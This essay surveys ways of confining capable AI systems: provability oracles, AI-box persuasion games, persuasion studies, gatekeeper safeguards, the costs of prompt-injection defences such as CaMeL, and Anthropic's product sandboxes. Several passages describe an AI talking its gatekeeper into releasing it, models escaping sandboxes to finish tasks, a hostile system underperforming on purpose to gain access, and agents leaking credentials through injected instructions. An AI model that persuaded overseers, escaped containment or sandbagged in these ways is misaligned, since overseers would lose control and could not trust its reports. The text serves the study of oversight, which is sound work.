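A program could extract a proof from the oracle with yes-or-no questions. It would first find the length of the shortest proof by asking whether a proof shorter than *n* bits exists, for various values of *n*. Then it would ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and so on for each bit. A million-bit proof takes about a million questions. The oracle cannot choose the proof's text, because the theorem fixes every answer.

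The answer "no" is harder to check. Producing a proof shows that one exists, but there is no equally simple way to show that a shorter one doesn't. The essay's solution is to use interactive proofs, in which a checker questions an untrusted prover and keeps its random choices secret. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The person hides the balls, secretly swaps them or leaves them alone, and asks the friend which it was. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Computer scientists have shown that exchanges of this kind can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long solving it would take.

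Finding the shortest proof could take a great deal of computing, because it is generally much harder than finding any proof, and the first one an AI finds may be far from the shortest. Hales reports that the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions with about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. The essay leaves open how much extra computing the prover would need for the exchange. The shortest proof may also be a poor one to learn from, since explanations add length.

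### Beyond mathematics

Most of the answers a laboratory wants from its research assistant are not theorems. For these, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's work on oracles suggests testing whether people can check the answer and whether they can undo any action they take based on it.

| Task | How people can check the answer | What the check may miss | Whether people can undo its use |
|---|---|---|---|
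| Prove a theorem | A proof checker, before anyone uses the result | A mistake in the formal statement | Yes, by withdrawing the result |
| Write software to a full specification | A proof checker, before anyone runs the program | Anything the specification omits | Mostly, but not if the program has leaked data |
| Design a protein that binds to a target | A laboratory test | Effects that nobody tested for | Yes in a test tube, less so in a patient |
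| Recommend an economic policy | The results, years later | What would have happened otherwise | Only in part |

Software comes closest to mathematics, because the claim that a program meets its specification can be stated as a theorem. But few programs have a full specification, and engineers often prove less. Lean's website gives the example of Cedar, an AWS language for writing rules about who may access what. Engineers proved security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then ran the model and the real program on the same inputs to check that their results matched. The proofs cover only the model, so confidence in the program customers use also depends on those tests.

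A protein has no such specification, but a laboratory can check whether it binds with a physical test that the oracle cannot influence. If the design fails, the laboratory has lost some weeks and materials. However, the laboratory has to make something the oracle designed, so the test is safe only when an unexpected result would stay in the test tube.

Advice on economic policy is hard to check and hard to reverse. Suppose a government adopts an oracle's tax reform and unemployment rises two years later. Economists can't observe the same country without the reform, so they may never agree on the cause, and repealing the law won't reopen the firms that closed. A small regional trial would make the advice easier to check and to reverse, but the government would have to wait for the results.

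An answer that is easy to check can still be dangerous, because checking protects people from false answers but not from what someone may do with a true one. The LessWrong essay lists finding flaws in software and breaking cryptographic systems among the things its oracle could clearly do. Anyone can check such an answer in moments by trying it.

### The objection that narrow answers change nothing

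Yudkowsky grants that a provability oracle may be safe but objects that it would be useless. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after the standard axioms of set theory, presents the argument as a dialogue. Alice proposes a question-answering AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon. Each time Bob finds a way it could do harm, she adds a restriction, such as layers of simulation, no information about humans, answers of a few bits, or a controlled release time. Once the only output is a checker's verdict on a theorem, Bob agrees that the system "might actually work" but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

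Bob's standard is what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal achievement, which changes the strategic situation, for instance by keeping anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Having a provability oracle does not stop a laboratory's competitors from building agents. Yudkowsky and alexei add that humanity could not agree to build only provability oracles indefinitely. Arbital's *Boxed AI* concludes that there is "no known way to save the world" by learning that chosen theorems have proofs.

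Even with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bob's question has no good answer. Proving that an AI design is aligned would be an obvious use for an oracle, but people would first have to define alignment in a formal language, which is a large part of the problem. Bob says that most of the work in his own field similarly lies in thinking of the theorems. He guesses that an oracle would have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades but his own research by a month at most. If the oracle also proposed the theorems, it would have ample opportunity to influence how people build AI.

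One reply, made in the LessWrong essay, is that interactive proofs could let a laboratory safely extract whole designs from a confined AI, perhaps even for molecular machines powerful enough to change the strategic situation. This depends on somebody writing a mathematical specification of such a machine, and the essay marks the idea as "unclear if possible". It describes the uses that are clearly possible as probably not pivotal, and predicts that news of them would draw more investment into AI.

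Others reject Bob's standard. *Pivotal act intentions* argues against the view that the best way to reduce the risk is for one team to use safe AI to shut down all the others, and holds that this view harms the institutions that adopt it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts Yudkowsky's claim that anything strong enough to prevent every rival AI cannot rely on weakness for its safety, but concludes that no single actor should attempt this. If safety comes from many partial contributions, a provability oracle needs only to make a good contribution. Bob dismisses that as adding one more thing to a big pool, but he gives no argument that many such contributions cannot be enough together.

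The most concrete contribution is to make the world harder for a hostile AI to attack. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that AI systems design software and infrastructure together with machine-checkable proofs of safety, which people can check even if the AI systems are not aligned. In 2023 the labour of writing proofs was a serious obstacle. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years for some 500,000 lines, whereas the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Line counts from different systems are a crude comparison, but writing proofs clearly takes far less labour than it did.

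Formally verifying software would remove many of the flaws an AI could use to break into other computers. It would not stop a competitor from training its own AI. It also would not prevent an AI from manipulating people, because nobody has formally specified what makes an argument honest.

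## Experiments with people as gatekeepers

Even a box with no technical flaws usually has a human gatekeeper, and an AI could escape by persuading this person to let it out. Chalmers and Vinge discussed this danger only in theory. In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing part of it with a game in which he played the AI.

### The AI-box game

The two players talk by text for at least two hours. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to the release. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and the AI player may not offer money or make threats outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up. They can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character. Yudkowsky wrote these rules after his first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time.

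One rule helps the AI player considerably. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and it counts as real within the game. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, whereas a real laboratory could test the cure independently. Another rule may make the game harder for the AI player than a real escape would be. A gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine has not lost, even if a real AI could use the machine to get out. The game therefore excludes Vinge's "helpful advice" and covers only open persuasion.

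Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for keeping him in, but both let him out. He later played three more games against people who offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. The gatekeeper he beat in that first game had decided beforehand to ignore the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to hold out.

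Nobody has published the transcripts. Yudkowsky explained in a July 2002 mailing-list message that people who read one would say they wouldn't have been convinced. People who don't know what happened find it harder to believe they are immune. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't find out why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper might have yielded to an argument or wanted to draw attention to the risks of AI.

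### Replications

Justin Corwin ran the longest series. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he played 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached, and they released him in many but not all of them.

A LessWrong user called Tuxedage played the AI in four games in 2013 and lost the first. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two later wins, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes how Tuxedage then played the AI against the two highest bidders and lost to both. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and the other five. Tuxedage gives an overall tally of three wins and three losses but does not list the games it includes.

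In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a user called Datawitch describes releasing the AI, played by a housemate called Ra, after about four hours. They played for no money and had not announced the game publicly beforehand.

| AI player | Games as the AI | Releases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, small stakes | 2 | 2 | He would have paid the gatekeeper for holding out |
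| Yudkowsky, large stakes | 3 | 1 | The gatekeeper would pay thousands of dollars for releasing him |
| Corwin | 26 | Many, but not all | No time limit |
| Tuxedage | 4 | 1 | The gatekeepers in the last two games were the highest bidders |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | No money at stake, and the players lived together |

These games show that some people yield to argument alone, including people who were sure they would not. Datawitch, for example, had thought losing was impossible. In another message from July 2002, Yudkowsky explained that he ran the experiment because people kept telling him they could not imagine anything an AI could say that would persuade them, and he wanted to show that they were wrong. An AI that is much better at persuasion than Ra would presumably do at least as well under the same conditions.

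The games do not establish how often gatekeepers yield. Without Corwin's series, the table contains ten games, five of which ended in release. Even if those ten were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. They are not, because the players chose whether to take part and whether to report the result. Suppose people played 100 games and only ten ended in release. If players reported every release but only one in nine of the other games, the published record would show ten releases in twenty games. A reader of Datawitch's account, who had won easily as a gatekeeper and never reported it, raised this possibility.

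The players' impressions are a poor substitute for a count of wins and losses. Before losing two games as the AI, Tuxedage estimated the chance of winning them at 90% and 85%. The gatekeepers put it at 2% and under 1%. Both held out, but afterwards they thought Tuxedage would beat an average person at least 80% of the time. By then, Tuxedage had won one game in four as the AI. Yudkowsky calls the results of his own games "strictly anecdotal evidence".

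A more basic objection is that a gatekeeper in the game knows that saying yes will release nothing. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* points out that prison guards seldom free prisoners voluntarily, even those more intelligent than they are, and argues that this makes the game results suspicious. Datawitch replies that the game is also easier than the real task, in which the gatekeeper might face a superintelligence as a full-time job. Both differences are real, and the games cannot show which matters more.

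Even a low success rate would not be very reassuring over many conversations. If an AI had an independent 1% chance of persuading its gatekeeper to release it in each conversation, the chance of at least one release in 300 conversations would be about 95%.

### Randomised studies of AI persuasion

Researchers have measured AI persuasion much more carefully outside the game, by randomly assigning people to different persuaders. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues gave 1,242 participants an online quiz that paid more for correct answers. During the quiz, some participants chatted with a persuader who pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed the model about 68% of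 the time and the human persuaders about 60%. The model was more persuasive than the humans whether it was pushing the right answer or the wrong one.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 models could change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people's agreement with a statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Further training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

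It is less clear whether a laboratory can protect gatekeepers by hiding facts about them, as Babcock and colleagues recommended. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few details about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than in a debate with another person. Without those details it had no reliable advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Both results concern basic personal details, and an AI research assistant that works with the same people for months would learn much more about them.

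### From an opinion to a broken rule

None of these three studies asked anyone to grant an AI more access. People can change an answer in a political survey without giving anything up, breaking a promise or needing permission. A trained employee knows in advance that a confined system might try to persuade them, and may lose their job if they connect it to the internet.

Average shifts in opinion are also poor predictors of decisions. Suppose a gatekeeper will release the assistant only if their confidence that it is safe exceeds 90 on a 100-point scale. A 16-point shift takes a gatekeeper who starts at 80 past the threshold, but takes one who starts at 20 only to 36. The same average effect could therefore produce no releases among sceptical staff and many among staff who already trust the system. A laboratory whose assistant has worked well for a year will probably have more staff who trust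 it.

The quiz is closer to a gatekeeper's work because participants had to make a decision and lost money if they were misled. Their task was more like that of a reviewer judging whether the assistant's analysis is correct than that of an employee deciding whether to break a rule. But a reviewer who accepts a false analysis may then approve more access without breaking any rule.

The experiments also gave the AI less opportunity to persuade its gatekeepers than it would have in a laboratory. The conversations were short, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. A confined assistant might talk to many employees over several months and need only one to give in. A direct test would use trained staff, a real rule and a real penalty for breaking it, and would compare how often the staff grant access with and without a particular safeguard.

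### Safeguards for gatekeepers

Yudkowsky's rules give a single gatekeeper the sole power and the right to release the AI. He left it for others to test variants with a committee, or with a gatekeeper who could physically release the AI but had no right to. Anders Sandberg also proposed a role-playing exercise with a committee in July 2002. Yudkowsky asked that anyone who ran Sandberg's version report it as role-play, because role-players want both sides to have a fair chance of winning.

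A committee is harder to persuade, but it may also refuse more of the requests it should grant. Suppose each gatekeeper decides independently, with a 20% chance of approving a dangerous request and a 10% chance of refusing a good one.

| Who must approve | Dangerous requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 20% | 10% |
| Two out of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

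Requiring all three gatekeepers to agree blocks nearly every dangerous request, but it also rejects over a quarter of the good ones. A majority vote blocks more dangerous requests and approves more good ones than a single gatekeeper does, and its main drawback is that it takes up two more people's time. These gains depend on how independent the gatekeepers are. If the same arguments persuade all of them, or they follow whoever speaks first, three may be little better than one. Gatekeepers who judge requests without conferring are more independent, but they can't pool what they know about a difficult case.

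Short exchanges give the AI less time to persuade. Datawitch gave in well after the two-hour mark, so a gatekeeper who stopped on time would have won. Tuxedage blamed one loss partly on an opponent who had to leave promptly, although the other opponent held out for five hours. Hackenburg and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that a conversation with an AI changed opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a short written message did.

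The loss of usefulness depends on how much explanation the work requires. A reviewer may need only a few minutes to confirm that the assistant is requesting a published data set. If the assistant proposes a new kind of experiment and its reasons take an hour to follow, a reviewer limited to ten minutes must either refuse it or approve it without understanding it. Throttling the assistant's answers restricts explanation even further. The laboratory could also rotate its reviewers so that none of them talks to the assistant for long, but each new reviewer would have to learn the project from scratch.

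A laboratory can also separate the people who talk to the AI from those who control its access. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a role-playing game's forum, Byzantine Laser compares this to a prison, where a guard who wanted to free a prisoner would still have to get past the guard at the front door. Another contributor notes that psychologists often talk to prisoners but never hold the keys. A scientist could work with the AI all day and send any request for access to a security officer who never speaks to it.

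This arrangement leaves the scientist's conversations unrestricted, so the assistant loses little usefulness while it works within its existing access. Work that keeps requiring new permissions is delayed more. If each request takes half a day and a project needs ten, the project loses up to five working days. Because the officer knows less about the research than the scientist does, the officer may refuse useful requests or simply trust the scientist's recommendation. An officer who handles dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them closely, much as users of AI agents come to approve permission requests out of habit.

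Even if the scientist cannot release the assistant, they can still do harm by following its advice. A contributor to the same discussion therefore suggests passing the assistant's answers to someone other than the person who asked the questions. Whoever acts on an answer would then have taken no part in the conversation that produced it. They also couldn't ask the assistant what it meant, so each unclear instruction would have to go back through the scientist.

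## Experiments that measure the work lost to restrictions

If an AI system completes a share *U*<sub>0</sub> of a set of tasks without a restriction and a share *U*<sub>1</sub> of the same tasks with it, the system retains

*R* = *U*<sub>1</sub> / *U*<sub>0</sub>

of its usefulness. A system that drops from 80% of tasks to 60% retains 75%. One that drops from 30% to 10% has also lost 20 percentage points, but it retains only a third of its usefulness.

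The restricted system may also be slower or more expensive. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 ways to protect AI agents and found that 33 needed extra computation. If a restriction makes each task *k* times as expensive, a laboratory with a fixed budget and more tasks than it can afford completes only *R*/*k* as much work as it would without the restriction.

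Most experiments that make this comparison deal with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Many use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel services.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

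1. A language model called the planner reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the email account.
3. A second language model, which is quarantined and has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The planner never sees the email.
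4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it is untrusted.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the labels against a written policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planner finishes writing the program before the email is opened. The instruction might still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL adds the labels and policies because separating the two models does not prevent this.

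The separation also makes the agent less useful. If the email says Bob has moved to another team and gives a colleague's name, an ordinary agent can look up the colleague. CaMeL can do so only if the planner has already written a branch for that case.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a relative loss of about 8%.

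Later experiments have mostly found larger losses. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL halved the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly weak model. The planner was allowed three retries instead of ten, but this explains only about four percentage points of the drop. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as working out which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. One agent divided the work among several others, and each ran CaMeL.

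| Experiment | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Usefulness retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, AgentDojo | Best reported result | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Hu and colleagues, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 50% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, industrial tasks | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 94% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, industrial tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 76% |
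| Peters-Gill and colleagues, industrial tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 32% |

The same restriction reduced one model's usefulness by 6% and another's by 68%. Stronger models tend to lose less, probably because they are better at foreseeing what a program will need, although Fable 5 lost much more than GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a program before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program then treated as data for the original dates.

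Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that running CaMeL on every agent did not fully protect the group, because one agent could pass untrusted text to another as an instruction. Closing this gap lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

They ran CaMeL without any policies, which leaves out a part of the design that greatly reduces its usefulness. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the difference on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with another. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either, so the policies alone removed nearly half of its remaining usefulness. The sample is small, and the margins of error are around 25 points. But the drop is easy to explain, because a policy that forbids payments based on untrusted files also forbids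 paying a bill that arrives as a file.

### Designs that lose less

Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, completed 65% to 75% of the same runs, depending on the model, with its policy checks always on. It first rehearses its program with simulated tools, where mistakes do no harm. Its planner can also "endorse" a particular use of untrusted data in advance, such as paying the amount stated in a file the user has named. Removing this option lowered one model's score from 65% to 54%. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, and in both the user had told the agent to follow a file that the attacker had replaced.

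Twin Agent, a design by Hu and colleagues, lets a small amount of untrusted information through during a task. One agent reads everything but cannot act. It passes only short hints to a second agent, which can act but doesn't read untrusted material. The researchers tested the design on 232 software bugs, treating the bug reports as untrusted.

| What the acting agent receives | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
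| The full bug report | 61.2% |
| Nothing from the bug report | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters at each step | 62.5% |

The zero is unsurprising, since an agent can hardly fix a bug without knowing what it is. In the last row, hints of 100 characters recovered all of the lost usefulness, although each hint carries at most about 660 bits if every character is one of the 95 on an English keyboard. Output bandwidth can therefore be very low without making the system less capable, at least when both agents can see how the work is going and the hint needs to supply only what is missing.

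The hints roughly doubled the cost of each task. On a fixed budget, *R*/*k* is about 1.02/2, so the laboratory would still get only about half as many bugs fixed. Longer hints also made attacks more likely to succeed. In a test designed to defeat Twin Agent, the attacker gained full control of the hints, and the acting agent did something malicious in 11 of 232 tasks. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, whereas CaMeL's separation rules out some attacks.

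The loss also depends on how finely a restriction distinguishes between actions. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that checks each tool call against written rules. In its AgentDojo test, an undefended agent completed 79% of the tasks and an agent with these checks completed 71%, retaining 89% of the undefended agent's usefulness. A cruder defence, which removes whole tools at the start of a task, retained only 74% because it removed some tools that the task required. It was also less secure, letting through 11.8% of attacks.

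Even careful checks can make an agent less useful on long tasks. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that denied 11.1% of legitimate actions. If such denials were independent, an agent would get through a seven-step task without one only about 44% of the time. Many agents could find another way to finish after a denial, so fewer tasks would probably fail than this figure implies, but a laboratory has to measure completed tasks to find out.

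Experiments also have to measure the work lost during attacks. *Kairos* (2026) describes a defence that holds back the effects of suspicious actions. Without attacks, an agent with this defence completed 51.7% of open-ended tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. During attacks, the defended agent completed 37.1% and the undefended agent 55.5%, because later steps often depended on the effects that the defence had held back.

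### Scores with and without tools

Developers often test a model with and without tools such as web search, which gives another estimate of how much access helps. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The trade publication R&D World (2026) compiled scores on it from developers' documents, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reports Fable 5's results on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real PDF documents.

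| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Usefulness retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 79% |
| GDP.pdf | Claude Fable 5 | 29.8% | 87.6% | 34% |

The exam questions depend mostly on knowledge and reasoning, so a model without tools does nearly as well as one with them. The difference between them reflects more than internet access. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page about the benchmark, the tools given to an earlier Mythos model let it search the web, run code and work through up to three million tokens (word fragments) of text. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam to keep the model from looking up the answers.

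Tools made far more difference on GDP.pdf, where the 87.6% came from letting the model run Python code. Reading a document this way needs no internet connection, so a laboratory could avoid most of this loss by letting the model run the code in a sandbox.

Some tasks consist of using the outside world. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. A model without web access could score only by already knowing the answers. OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, is a mixed case. An agent needs a computer to edit a spreadsheet, for example, but the computer doesn't need a network connection.

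A laboratory's overall loss depends on its mixture of tasks. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the unrestricted system's useful work that comes from tasks of type *i*, and *R*<sub>*i*</sub> the share retained on those tasks, the total is

*R* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *R*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Suppose half of an AI research assistant's useful work is answering hard technical questions and the other half is gathering current data from the web. If confinement preserves 91% of the first half and none of the second, the assistant keeps about 46% of its usefulness. A laboratory that tested it only on the technical questions would measure a 9% loss and conclude that confinement reduces usefulness only slightly.

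### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo is a favourable test for CaMeL. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it discovers. They built 60 tasks that all require this and average seven steps, and CaMeL was among the defences whose usefulness fell severely on them. The 92% that CaMeL retained in the original experiment therefore applies mainly to work that can be planned in advance, which excludes most research.

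None of these benchmarks includes running a clinical trial or managing a company for a year. Such tasks are hard to score, and people would not normally give them to a confined system. But a very capable system may be most valuable for these tasks, so an average over the tested tasks could greatly understate the loss from confinement.

A restriction can also seem to reduce usefulness only slightly because its designers adapted it to the test. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. With general instructions, the planner solved 11 of 60 OSWorld tasks within three attempts. After they studied successful OSWorld plans, wrote the common pattern into the instructions and gave the planner a new function for checking what was on the screen, it solved 35. Some of this improvement would carry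 over to other work, since cookie banners appear on many websites, but measuring how much would require new tasks.

The measured loss also depends on how many attempts the agent gets at each task. Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that an unrestricted agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, and it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the restricted agent solved 28%. The higher figure is relevant only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no damage. Both figures may exaggerate the loss, because the unrestricted agent might not have solved all 109 tasks a second time.

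These designs mainly protect an agent from outsiders, which is their most important limitation for confinement. CaMeL assumes that the planner is trying to do what the user asked. A planner working against its operators could write a harmful program itself, and the interpreter would run it unless a policy blocked it.

The policies would still offer some protection. Garby and colleagues proved that, in their system, a program containing no endorsements must obey the policies even if the model that wrote it is fully compromised. But a hostile planner could endorse anything unless the surrounding software limited endorsements. CaMeL's policies removed nearly half of its usefulness in the banking tests, and endorsements helped Randori avoid such a loss. The versions of these designs that lose the least usefulness are therefore the least likely to restrain a hostile system.

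The comparison is also accurate only if the system tries equally hard with and without the restriction. A hostile system could deliberately do worse when confined to gain more access, and the laboratory would then overestimate how much work is lost to the restriction.

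## How developers and testers confine systems in practice

Companies that sell AI agents have to decide how tightly to confine each one, and customers soon notice if the restrictions get in the way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains how the company made this choice for three products built on its Claude models. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants this access routinely and reports that its developers are more productive as a result.

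Anthropic uses confinement to limit the worst-case damage from a failure. If a failure becomes ten times less likely but would do ten times as much damage, the expected loss stays the same, but the worst case is ten times worse. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that the model could do too much damage.

### Three products, three boxes

The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a temporary container, a sandbox on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. Because the code does not run on the user's computer, a failure can do little damage there. But Claude also cannot open files on that computer, and it has no lasting workspace, which makes long projects harder.

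Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the user's own machine because such an agent is of limited use without access to the user's files, commands and network. Its sandbox lets it read files but change only those in the project folder, and blocks the network by default.

Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. Anthropic's first version ran entirely inside a sealed virtual machine with access to little beyond a folder the user chose. Passwords and other credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Users can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them, so they don't have to choose between full access and none.

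| Arrangement | What the system can do | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on a server | Run code and create files during one session | The user's computer, Anthropic's servers and other customers | No access to the files on the user's computer and no lasting workspace |
| Sandbox on the user's machine | Read files, change those in the project folder and go online with permission | Files outside the project folder, and the connection to the outside | Little delay, but the user must understand the commands Claude asks about |
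| Sealed virtual machine | Work in a folder the user selects | The rest of the user's computer, including stored credentials | Time to start a whole virtual machine, and less visibility for security staff |

Anthropic chose between the sandbox and the virtual machine based on whether users can judge if a command is safe. Programmers usually can, so Claude Code runs in a sandbox and can ask them for approval. Most office workers can't, and a question they don't understand doesn't protect them, so Cowork runs in a virtual machine with a fixed boundary. Anthropic considers it a mistake to restrict experts needlessly or to rely on other users for decisions they are not equipped to make.

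### Fewer permission requests

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or went online, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and the problem appeared within weeks of the launch.

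The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because Claude no longer has to ask about most actions inside the boundary. For example, a programmer who used to spend 15 seconds on each of 100 daily requests would now get 16, which would take 4 minutes instead of 25. The programmer could also spend a minute and a half on each request without taking longer than before. The agent also spends less time waiting for answers.

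A firm boundary can make an agent both safer and more useful than one that has to ask about every step. Gwern argued that people would remove human approval for economic reasons, because it slows everything else down. Anthropic removed much of it from Claude Code, but replaced it with a limit on where the agent can act. In its sandbox, Claude Code is still somewhat less useful than an unrestricted agent when a task requires the network.

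Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They tend to supervise the task as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This works only if they notice the problem, which becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

Anthropic also lets a second model decide some approvals, in a setting called auto mode. This model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes beyond what the user wanted. If its errors were independent, a session with 200 harmless commands would have about a 45% chance of finishing without a needless interruption, and a session with five overeager actions would have about a 61% chance of letting at least one through. Because of these error rates, Anthropic recommends auto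 mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

### Leaks through permitted routes

Confinement also doesn't depend on the source of the harm. Anthropic considers three possible sources: a malicious or careless user, an attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the model itself. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, which it describes as an attempt to be helpful. None of the three can extract a password from a sandbox that never contained it.

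In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the colleague's credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated trials. The model's safeguards gave almost no protection because the instructions came from the legitimate user, as instructions normally do. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the transfer or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

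However, a useful agent needs some connection to the outside. Cowork must contact Anthropic's own service to work, and an outside report showed that an attacker could use this permitted connection to obtain a user's documents, even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Lampson had described the same problem with the bill that a confined program must be allowed to send. Anthropic's remedy resembles his. Software now inspects each request to the service and allows only those that belong to the user's own session.

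In both Claude Code and Cowork, the established tools for isolating programs worked, and the flaws were in software that Anthropic had written around them. A proof that virtual machines stay apart therefore gives customers limited reassurance, because it covers a component that was already dependable. The weak points are the connections that make the product useful. Moon and Varshney's proofs are more relevant because they cover the software that carries out an agent's requests, but they still depend on someone foreseeing what each permitted connection can do and writing a policy that accounts for it.

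### Boundaries that developers loosened

In the first version of Cowork, the program that runs the agent was inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic soon moved that program outside, and Claude can now still answer the user and help find the fault when this happens. The code Claude writes still runs inside, under the same limits on file and network access, and Anthropic judges that the change had minimal effect on security.

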